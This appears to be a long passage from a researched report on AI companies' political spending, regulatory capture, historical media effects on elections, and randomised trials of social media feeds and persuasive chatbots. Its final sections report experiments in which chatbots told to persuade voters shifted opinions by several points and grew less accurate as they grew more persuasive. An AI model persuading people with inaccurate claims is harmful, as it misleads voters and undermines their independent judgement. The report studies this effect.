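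Reports of the AI industry's spending for Graham range from just over $2 million to $4.8 million. The lowest figure, from the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, covers only American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives the highest figure, which combines spending by American Mission and a newer group, Building the Future. NDTV Profit's $4.1 million and the $4.5 million in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) are probably earlier or narrower counts. Miller and colleagues attribute all $4.8 million to Building the Future, which they describe as closely linked to Leading the Future.

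Much of the AI money arrived because Graham was already in trouble, so it may not have caused her defeat. The main Republican super PAC for Senate races also put in $5 million, which CBS News' *GOP super PAC pours $5 million into Darline Graham's South Carolina Senate* race took as a sign that the party was worried. Republicans were losing across the country, as the president's party usually does in midterms, and voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. The safer conclusion is that AI money could not save a weak candidate in a bad year and gave her opponent something to attack.

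Newsweek made a broader claim of the same kind. It had scored every member of Congress on AI policy, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "boosters" of the technology. That share means little unless it is well above the share among Republicans who kept their seats. If nearly all House Republicans in close districts were boosters, most of the losers would have been boosters even if no voter had thought about AI.

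### What win rates cannot show

NDTV Profit reported just after the election that 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed had won, or 85%, with two races still uncalled. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17, or 59%. The higher rate for Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, may not reflect the effect of its spending, because a network can raise its win rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. For example, a network that supports 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 50% chance should expect about 43 winners even if its money changes nothing.

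Leading the Future's general-election spending roughly followed this pattern. Sledge, writing for The Intercept, compared federal spending records with independent race ratings in late October and found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent just $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, while its network reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future ultimately spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to a WIRED report that Stan cites.

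The 5% figure understates how hard the networks tried to change results, because in a safe seat the primary decides who goes to Congress. Sledge found that most of the $50.7 million the networks spent on primaries went to races whose outcome was in doubt. Counting seats, however, can overstate success in primaries. In White's *Election results*, which combines crypto and AI money, super PACs achieved their aim in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, but only 72% of the dollars were on the winning side, because the groups won more often where they spent less.

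A political group can also help a candidate win without persuading voters about AI. Before the Texas primary, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for the House. The advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won the nomination and presumably knew who had helped him. His voters may not have known, and they had not endorsed light regulation in any meaningful sense.

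Politicians who benefit from Leading the Future's spending may not stay loyal to its funders, however. Donalds endorsed state AI regulation that the funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after the election. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear angry voters more than pro-AI spending. He may well be right, since two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good.

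Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The industry therefore needs only a minority of senators on its side to block a law or to demand concessions in exchange for letting it through. Spending on safe incumbents from both parties makes sense for that purpose, even though it doesn't change who wins.

A political network might have the most influence through money it never has to spend. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, accused Leading the Future of trying to intimidate lawmakers into silence on AI safety. If a legislator drops a bill because a network has $100 million in the bank, no spending report will show it. To detect this effect, researchers would need to find out which bills legislators had planned before the threat, and whether the legislators most vulnerable to a primary challenge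 backed down more often than others.

The limited evidence suggests that the threat weakened during 2026. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI super PAC money, and won his race for the state Senate in June. Crypto groups spent another $64 million to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won. These wins may give a skewed picture, though, because politicians who defied the industry and lost would get less attention, and those who were too afraid to defy it would get none.

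### Bills, blueprints and lobbying

Companies can also help to write the rules that bind them, and lobbyists do much of this work. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei, Ezell and colleagues cite in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. Lobbyists in Washington must disclose the subjects they work on and the money involved, but not the changes they asked for. Public proposals and leaked drafts are therefore a better guide to what a company wants than spending totals.

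The oversight designs that the heads of the three leading companies published in the summer of 2026 each borrowed from an existing regulator. Görgen describes them as follows:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic took the US Federal Aviation Administration as his model. Outside testers would have to examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. The government could block releases and fine companies a share of their revenue.
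- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind took FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. The industry would fund a similar body, and developers would give it their frontier models up to 30 days before release. They would do so voluntarily at first, and under a legal duty once the process had proved itself.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI took the International Atomic Energy Agency. A forum under American leadership would set global standards, and countries would have to follow them to get access to the technology.

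Görgen's worry that AI companies are designing their own regulator applies most obviously to Hassabis's plan, because the industry would pay for the body that examines it. But FINRA also answers to a government agency, so it matters more whether officials could overrule the new body. Of the three plans, Altman's would leave voters outside the United States with the least influence. Amodei's would expose Anthropic to fines and blocked releases, which makes it harder to dismiss as self-serving, although a company that expects to pass strict tests may benefit from them.

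In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not have required model evaluators to hold a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill then before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

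The private draft made the power to block a release much harder to use than it was in Amodei's public design. Anthropic might have judged that only a modest bill could pass, or it might have wanted less regulation than its chief executive's public design implied. The company conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, but only after the leak. This is a good argument for making companies publish the legislative text they give to lawmakers.

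### Does any of this count as regulatory capture?

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. People often use the term more loosely, for any rule that a large company likes. Under the stricter definition, influence that changes nothing is not capture, and neither is a bad law that industry did not cause. Companies can also improve a law, since they often know more about the technology than officials do.

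Wei and colleagues' definition of regulatory capture covers both rules that are too strict and rules that are too weak. David Sacks's complaint that Anthropic wants regulation only it can meet fits the older idea of capture, in which an established firm uses strict rules to keep out competitors. Most of the experts in the 17 interviews Wei and colleagues conducted in early 2024 worried more about weak regulation or none. The channel of industry influence they named most often was agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems and solutions officials consider. Most did not think industry had captured American AI policy at that time.

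By this definition, the three chief executives' designs are only attempts to set the agenda, because no legislature has adopted any of them. No legislature has adopted Anthropic's leaked bill either, so it doesn't meet the definition. Bores's defeat was an election result, not a policy, and the winner supported the law that had made Bores a target.

The RAISE Act is a stronger candidate for capture. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul got lawmakers to reduce the penalties and weaken the reporting duties for AI companies, which brought the law closer to California's. Leading the Future supported the final version while still opposing Bores, who had wanted the stronger one. The changes moved the law in the direction the industry preferred, but Hochul may have had her own reasons for them, and similar rules in two large states make compliance easier without necessarily making anyone less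 safe. Calling this capture would require evidence that companies persuaded her and that New Yorkers lost protection they needed.

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, which resembles what the experts feared most, but industry capture may not be the reason. Congress passes few major laws on any subject, and the parties disagree about preemption for their own reasons. A better test of capture will come after the new Congress takes office in January 2027. If senators from both parties support a strong bill and members the networks backed block it, the evidence of capture will be much stronger. By this measure, Callander's race between regulators and a growing industry is still undecided.

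### How governments and voters have pushed back

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to be able to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to remove its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

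Hegseth's defenders can fairly argue that an elected government, not a private company, should decide how the armed forces use their tools. But the Pentagon could have enforced that principle by buying from someone else. Instead, it tried to cut the company off from other customers, in a dispute about uses of AI on which Congress had not set clear rules. This was mainly an exercise of executive power, which the courts partly checked. Congress could bring such uses under democratic control by passing a law on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would bind the Pentagon as well as its suppliers.

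The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

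The FTC probe is an exercise of both democratic control and executive power. Congress long ago gave the commission its authority over unfair and deceptive practices, and companies can challenge a subpoena in court. But Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members in 2025, which gave the president more influence over it. An administration could use such an investigation to punish a company it dislikes. OpenAI's inclusion is some evidence that this is not happening here, since Brockman and his wife gave $50 million in this election, primarily to Republican campaigns. Whether the commission treats companies with similar faults alike will be better evidence than which companies it subpoenaed.

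Voters exercised the most direct control in November, when they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by Stan's count. They could refuse something the companies needed without relying on a minister or a friendly legislator. But a developer can usually look for another site, so these votes affect where the industry builds far more than how it trains or releases its models.

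## Television and the internet as natural experiments

AI companies also reach voters through their products, which may eventually matter more than their donations. Chatbots are too new for anyone to have followed their effects over several elections. Researchers can do this for television and the mobile internet by comparing places that got them early with places that got them years later.

### How to compare places with and without a medium

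Suppose a cable company adds a news channel in one town but not in the next. Between two elections, the Republican vote rises from 46% to 50% in the first town and from 44% to 47.5% in the second. The increase is half a percentage point larger in the first town, and that is the estimated effect of the channel. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Comparing only the final results would overstate the effect, because the first town was more Republican to begin with.

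The comparison is fair only if both towns would have changed by the same amount without the channel. It fails if the company chose towns that were already moving to the right, or if a big employer closed in one town that year. Researchers usually check earlier elections to see whether the towns' votes were already diverging. The comparison will also underestimate the channel's effect if residents of the second town watch it by satellite.

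Even a fair comparison between towns misses a medium's effects on the whole country. If a channel makes every senator more extreme, comparing a town that has the channel with one that doesn't will not show this effect, because both towns have the same senators. Most fears about democracy concern whole countries, so this method could easily miss the largest harms and benefits.

### Fox News and the Republican vote

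Fox News began broadcasting in October 1996, and four years later it was available in about a fifth of American towns with cable. Whether a town got the channel depended a good deal on which company held the local cable monopoly and when that company signed with Fox. AT&T's cable business carried Fox News in 32.5% of its towns, while Adelphia carried it in 7.5%.

DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared 9,256 towns in 28 states. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican vote share rose 0.4 points more in towns with Fox News than in other towns in the same congressional district, and 0.7 points more than in other towns in the same county. They estimate that Fox moved about 200,000 votes nationwide, including more than 10,000 in Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes. Republicans also gained in Senate races that Fox hardly covered, so the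 channel seems to have changed viewers' general politics and not only their opinion of Bush.

The result depends on statistical adjustments. In the raw figures, towns with Fox became very slightly less Republican, and the effect becomes clearly positive only after adjusting for the size of the cable system and the town's population. The adjustments are reasonable, because Fox went first to large cable systems. But an earlier draft found no effect. DellaVigna and Kaplan later removed towns with unreliable data, added four states and gave more weight to towns with more voters. Two checks support the final version. Towns that had Fox by 2000 had not been drifting towards the Republicans before it arrived, and towns that got Fox only after 2000 did not shift unusually in that year's election.

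*Bias in Cable News*, by Martin and Yurukoglu, used a different accident, the channel number that Fox happened to have in each place. It found that Fox raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among viewers who watched 2.5 more minutes a week because of its channel position. Channel numbers did not predict how counties had voted in 1996, so cable companies do not seem to have given Fox better positions in Republican areas. Two separate accidents therefore show an effect in the same direction, which makes the effect much more believable.

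The Fox effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels. Ten extra channels reduced it by 0.13 to 0.19 points. This gives some support to worries about concentration, because a slanted source seems to matter more when it has fewer competitors. However, every town could already watch CNN, so the extra channels may have drawn viewers away from Fox without giving them another view of politics.

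### What share of viewers did Fox persuade?

An effect of 0.4 points sounds tiny, but most people in a town with Fox never watched it, and many of its viewers were already Republicans. The persuasion rate corrects for both. It is the share of people whom a message convinces, among those who received it and were not already doing what it urged. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, give this formula:

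f = (yT − yC) / [(eT − eC) × (1 − y0)]

- f is the persuasion rate.
- yT and yC are the shares of people who behave as the message urges in places with and without the medium.
- eT and eC are the shares who receive the message in those places.
- y0 is the share who would behave that way without any message.

Vote share counts only people who voted, so the result must also be multiplied by turnout. If 56 of every 100 adults vote, one convert moves the vote share by more than a percentage point.

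In the comparison within congressional districts, Fox raised the Republican vote share by 0.42 percentage points. Having Fox on cable raised the share of people who watched it in a given week by 12.71 percentage points. About 54.7% of voters did not vote Republican, and turnout was 56.0%. The persuasion rate, meaning the share of viewers Fox convinced out of those it could have convinced, is therefore 0.0042 × 0.560 / (0.1271 × 0.547), or roughly 3.4%.

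The comparison within counties gives 8.3%. Both figures are based on everyone who remembered watching Fox in the past week. Counting only people who watched for at least half an hour at a stretch raises the rates to 11.6% and 28.3%. Much of the range from 3% to 28% therefore depends on how a viewer is defined.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow put the persuasion rate at about 10% for an independent Russian television station that opposed the government in 1999, and at 1% for letters reminding Americans to vote. These comparisons are rough because, as Jun and Lee (2018) show in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, the usual formula does not, in general, describe any real group of people. For Fox, it combines the effect on the votes of people who watched because their cable company carried the channel with the share of the whole town still open to persuasion.

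They propose upper and lower limits instead. For the Fox figures, these limits would put the rate for all adults anywhere from under 1% to 100%, because town records cannot show how people who never watched would have reacted. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) makes the same criticism of a 17% rate calculated from votes for Silvio Berlusconi's coalition in Italy. Persuasion rates can show that a small change in votes may reflect a large effect on viewers, but one study's rate should not be applied to a different medium.

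### Berlusconi's entertainment television

Fox broadcast political opinion. Berlusconi's network, later named Mediaset, showed films and light entertainment in the 1980s and had no news programmes until 1991, yet it also seems to have influenced elections.

Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, studied the network in 1985, when about half of Italians could receive it well. Two towns at the same distance from a transmitter might get very different signals if a mountain blocked one of them. They calculated the signal in about 7,500 municipalities and compared places within the same small area. In 1994, Berlusconi's new party, Forza Italia, got 0.85 percentage points more of the vote for each standard deviation (a typical gap between municipalities) of 1985 signal strength. Almost everyone could watch by 1990, so this difference reflects only about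 three extra years of viewing.

The difference lasted for five elections, until 2008. In 2013 it disappeared, and the same municipalities gave about half a percentage point more to the Five Star Movement, a populist party with quite different policies. The 2013 result is weaker evidence than the rest because it is one of more than fifty estimates for different parties, elections and turnout, and a few of those would look significant by chance.

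The effect was largest among people who were under 10 or over 54 in 1985, the age groups that watched the most television. Those who had early access as children did worse on reading and arithmetic tests as adults and took less interest in politics. Older viewers grew attached to the network and later watched its news, which favoured Berlusconi.

Italy's attempt to regulate the network is relevant to both the timing claim and the concentration claim. Private stations could legally broadcast only locally, and in October 1984 judges in three cities ordered the seizure of Berlusconi's transmitters. Prime Minister Bettino Craxi, his political sponsor, legalised national broadcasting by emergency decree. The network expanded to reach 98% of the population by 1990. Berlusconi entered politics partly because he feared that the left would win in 1994 and reform the media industry.

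Enforcing the law would have been far easier in 1984 than after Berlusconi, the network's owner, became prime minister. Nobody in 1984 could have foreseen the party he founded nine years later, but the judges did not need to foresee it to enforce a limit on private national broadcasting. Such a limit can prevent harms that lawmakers never imagined. It can also prevent benefits, so it does not resolve Collingridge's dilemma.

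### Mobile internet and trust in government

Third-generation (3G) networks were the first to let people browse the web and watch videos easily on a phone. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) matched the spread of these networks to surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. In an average region, 39% of people gained access over the decade. This reduced confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%.

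Guriev and colleagues found no change in confidence before 3G arrived. Their main result also held when they used lightning as a second source of accidental variation, since frequent strikes damage equipment and slow the building of networks. Confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without the internet, did not change after 3G arrived.

Lower trust is not necessarily bad for democracy. In many places, people seem to have trusted their governments less because they had learned something true. 3G lowered trust only where the government did not censor the internet, and lowered it more where the government controlled newspapers and television. Real corruption scandals raised perceptions of corruption more in regions with 3G. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, approval of the government rose.

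Elections in Europe give more reason for concern. Across 102 elections in 33 democracies, a decade of 3G expansion in an average region reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists gained 3.6. Other opposition parties gained nothing. If voters had learned only that their governments were bad, some should have moved to those parties too.

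Social media may not fully explain the loss of trust. *The Political Consequences of Africa's Mobile Revolution* (Yeandle 2025) links lower trust in government among remote rural Africans to ordinary phone calls with relatives in cities. Guriev and colleagues had earlier found that the older networks, which carried calls and texts, were associated with slightly higher approval, if anything. Both results may be right, because an average across many countries can hide what happens in isolated villages.

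### How television changed family life

Television has also changed social norms without any law. Robert Jensen and Emily Oster (2009) followed about 2,700 households in 180 Indian villages from 2001 to 2003, during which 21 of the villages got cable television. In those villages, women became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife and less likely to prefer sons. They also gained more say in household decisions and had fewer children. Some of these changes were as large as the difference associated with about five years of schooling. Some women may only have learned from television which answers an interviewer would approve of, but that cannot easily explain the fall in births.

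In Brazil, Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea (2012) studied the network Globo, which dominated soap opera production and reached different areas at different times from 1965. The heroines of its soap operas had much smaller families than real Brazilian women, and most had no children. Women in areas with Globo's signal became about 5% less likely to give birth in a given year. A rival network that relied on imported programmes had no such effect, which suggests that the stories mattered, not just the time spent watching.

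Many people would welcome both changes, but Globo never asked Brazilians whether they wanted smaller families, and one company's scriptwriters seem to have influenced millions of private decisions. People who worry about concentrated control over chatbots have reason to worry about this kind of influence too, even when they like the result.

### Evidence for small and mixed effects

From the 1940s, surveys that followed American voters through presidential campaigns found that few changed sides, and for decades most researchers believed the media had minimal effects. Some recent work still supports that view. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, reanalysed the effect of televised presidential debates and found that even the highest persuasion rates consistent with the data were modest. This doesn't contradict the Fox result, because a debate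 gives both sides equal time and lasts one evening.

Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2017) found that polarisation had grown fastest among older Americans, who used the internet and social media the least. If the internet were driving polarisation, the growth should have been fastest among the people who were online the most. In a later comparison of 12 rich countries, the same economists found that hostility between parties' supporters had risen fastest in the United States and fallen in several other countries, although internet use had grown in all of them. The internet is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of polarisation, but it could still contribute indirectly, for example if cable news hosts take their material from social media and older people then see it on television.

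The broadest summary is a systematic review of 496 studies of digital media and democracy, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and co-authors in 2023. The review found that digital media tend to be associated with more political participation and exposure to news, especially in autocracies and new democracies. They also tend to be associated with lower trust, more populism and more polarisation, especially in established democracies. Only about two dozen of the studies could separate cause from correlation, and the review counts how many results point in each direction without averaging the sizes of the effects. It is good evidence that the effects are mixed, but it cannot show whether the harms outweigh the benefits.

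Published studies probably overstate the typical effect, because journals are more likely to publish striking results. DellaVigna and Kaplan's work would be less well known if they had stopped at their first draft, whose results were less striking.

### How long it took to find out

The table compares when each medium arrived with when its effect began and when researchers published it in a journal.

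| Medium | Arrival | When the effect appeared | How long it lasted | Study published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 1996 | By the 2000 election | At least until 2004 | 2007 |
| Mediaset | Early 1980s | 1994, the first election with Berlusconi's party | Until 2008 | 2019 |
| 3G internet | From 2001 | Soon after coverage rose in a region | Not known for any one region | 2021 |
| Cable in Indian villages | 2001–03 | Within about a year | Not known after 2003 | 2009 |
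| Globo in Brazil | From 1965 | Within a few years of the signal's arrival | At least until 1991 | 2012 |

Except for Mediaset's, the effects appeared fairly quickly, but the studies took much longer. Fox had been on the air for almost eleven years when the study of its effects came out, and was already large and established. Part of the delay was avoidable. The Fox study required cable and voting records from thousands of towns, which nobody had assembled in advance, while researchers in India detected a change almost immediately because they were already surveying the villages every year. A government that wants to know how AI affects its citizens should start surveying them before the next product arrives.

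Early measurement can also mislead. Guriev and colleagues describe studies of Germany, Britain and Italy in which early broadband distracted people from politics and lowered turnout without helping any party. In Italy, it began to help the Five Star Movement only after 2008, once social media had emerged. A regulator in 2005 could have measured the effect of broadband correctly and still been wrong about the following decade. This is a harder form of Collingridge's dilemma, because people kept finding new uses for the same cables.

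### Why AI may be different

Chatbots reached most of the world at about the same time, so researchers can't compare towns that had them with towns that didn't. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after an order from the data protection authority, but the block lasted only about a month, hardly long enough to affect an election. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 everywhere in June 2026, which left no unaffected places for comparison. Comparing heavy chatbot users with other people provides much weaker evidence, because the two groups differ in age, education and work, all of which also affect how they vote. Governments could still create better comparisons by introducing AI tutors or advice services in some districts before others. Following Gans's advice to try an uncertain technology in only part of the economy would also leave a comparison group.

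Everyone who watched Fox at a given hour saw the same programme, but two people who ask a chatbot about immigration may get different answers. The developer can also change the model the following week. If a chatbot pushed some users to the left and others to the right, its average effect on votes could be close to zero even as it made the country more divided.

Television also influenced people partly by taking up their time. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe research finding that its arrival in the United States reduced turnout in congressional elections by about 2 percentage points a decade, largely because people gave up local newspapers. Chatbots might also reduce turnout if people use them instead of newspapers, or raise it if they use them instead of watching television.

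AI could have a larger effect than Fox because a single system can reach far more people. In 2000, about 17% of Americans said they had watched Fox in the past week. Suppose that half of all voters used one slanted chatbot, that half of those users did not already support the party it favoured, and that it persuaded 3% of that group. The party would gain 0.75 percentage points, enough to decide a close election. The 3% is an assumption borrowed from television. Researchers have no places without chatbots to use for comparison, so to measure the real figure they have to randomly vary what people see in their feeds or which chatbot they talk to.

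## Randomised experiments on social media feeds and AI chatbots

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets a different feed or talks to a persuasive chatbot, so the groups should otherwise be alike on average. Any later gap in their opinions is probably an effect of the feed or the chatbot. The largest feed trials, which took place several years before the largest chatbot trials, show how easily a sound experiment can address a narrower question than the one people care about.

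### Feeds during the 2020 election

During the 2020 US presidential campaign, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to test several popular remedies for the political harms of social media. Under their agreement, Meta could not block any results.

*The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) tested the most drastic remedy, which was leaving the platform. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid a random 27% to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before election day, and the rest to do so for one week. The people who left for longer took less part in politics, mainly because they did less of it online. Their political views, their opinion of the other party and their beliefs about election fraud changed little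 or not at all. Leaving Facebook may have made people slightly less likely to vote for Trump, as Nieman Lab (2024) reported, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) tested a milder remedy, replacing some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but saw more political and more untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

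Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested a remedy for echo chambers: showing people less content from like-minded sources. The median American user got about half of their Facebook content from friends, pages and groups with similar politics, and about 15% from those with opposing politics. For three months, the researchers cut the like-minded share from about 54% to 36% for some of their 23,377 participants. Most of what replaced it came from politically neutral sources. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims.

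Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, for example, that limit would be 2.4 points. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence against a large effect but little evidence for or against an effect of one or two points. More importantly, all three remedies took something away from people who already used the platforms, so testing them could not show how the platforms had already affected those people.

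### Hostile posts on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder posts on X without the platform's cooperation. During the 2024 presidential campaign, the extension identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour as participants scrolled. For ten days, it moved these posts down for some of the 1,256 participants, moved them up for others, and left the remaining feeds unchanged.

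People who saw fewer hostile posts felt warmer towards the other party by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to roughly three years of change in how Americans feel about the opposing party.

This result doesn't really contradict the Facebook experiments. Nyhan and colleagues showed people less of everything from like-minded sources, including holiday photographs, while Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts most likely to cause hostility. An effect of 2 points might also have been too small for the Facebook experiment to detect. The Piccardi experiment lasted only ten days, so the effect could have faded soon afterwards or grown if the treatment had continued.

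### Why switching off an algorithm may not undo its effects

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, which adds posts from accounts they don't follow and reorders the rest. About three-quarters of the 4,965 American participants were using the algorithmic feed when the experiment began. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

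Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched became:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime;
- 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable;
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

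Switching the algorithm on shifted opinions by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Switching it off did not move opinions back. A small sample cannot explain this, because 3,759 people started on the algorithm and 1,206 on the chronological feed. Neither change affected party loyalty or dislike of the other party.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by whom people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did, and less than half as many from news organisations. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts they would have kept seeing in a chronological feed. Most people who switched it off had presumably chosen which accounts to follow while using the algorithm, and they kept following them.

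If this explanation is right, the list of accounts a user follows is a small case of entrenchment. A rule making the chronological feed the default would have done more in 2016, when the platform introduced its algorithm, than in 2023, when most users had already spent years with it. A regulator who acted late would have to intervene in which accounts people follow, which is much more intrusive than changing a setting. The Facebook results would also mean less than they seem to, because an experiment that turned off the algorithm in 2020 could not measure the effects it had already had.

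However, nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off. The asymmetry comes from comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds beforehand. People who had picked the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and got similar results, but they acknowledge that the groups could differ in personality. Seven weeks may also be too short for old habits to fade. The 2020 deactivation study fits the explanation poorly, since people who left Facebook stopped seeing every account they followed there and still hardly changed their views. The result is good evidence that an algorithm can change opinions, but it only suggests that the change is hard to reverse.

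### How far a chatbot can move voters

The chatbot experiments have mostly found larger effects than the feed experiments, but under more artificial conditions. Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,306 Americans about two months before the 2024 election. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. A realistic estimate for the effect of political advertising is less than one percentage point of the vote.

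The effects varied widely. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, but the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters only 1.51 points towards Trump, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The effect also reached double digits for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump long before 2024, while few had thought much about psychedelics. If so, chatbots will have the least influence on famous candidates and the most on obscure ballot questions, local elections and technical subjects such as AI policy.

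British experiments on policy questions found effects similar in size to the Canadian and Polish ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. The average effect across models and instructions was 9.4 points.

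### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The British sample was large enough to compare many ways of making a chatbot more persuasive:

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation, instead of a 200-word message written by the same model | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies, for open models | 2.3 |
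| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The small effect of personal information is reassuring, because many people fear that AI will exploit what it knows about each voter. The most persuasive techniques worked mostly by adding more factual claims to the conversation. Telling the model to use a strategy from psychology, such as appealing to the other person's moral values, was less effective than simply telling it to persuade.

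Studies disagree somewhat about whether conversation itself helps. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The two teams agree that tailoring adds little. On conversation, the British result seems more reliable, since a smaller experiment could easily miss a difference of 3 points.

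The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed only in the later stages of training, so a company could make a popular chatbot considerably more persuasive through a routine update, without intending to and without its users noticing. But with the reply-picking technique, a small open model that can run on a laptop was at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Limiting access to the largest models would therefore not keep persuasive AI away from a small extremist group. Unlike a company with a billion users, though, the group would still have to find people willing to talk to its chatbot.

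### The cost in accuracy

In the British experiments, an automated fact-checker that largely agreed with professional fact-checkers rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate. Claims were less accurate in the most persuasive settings. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot with every persuasive feature would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

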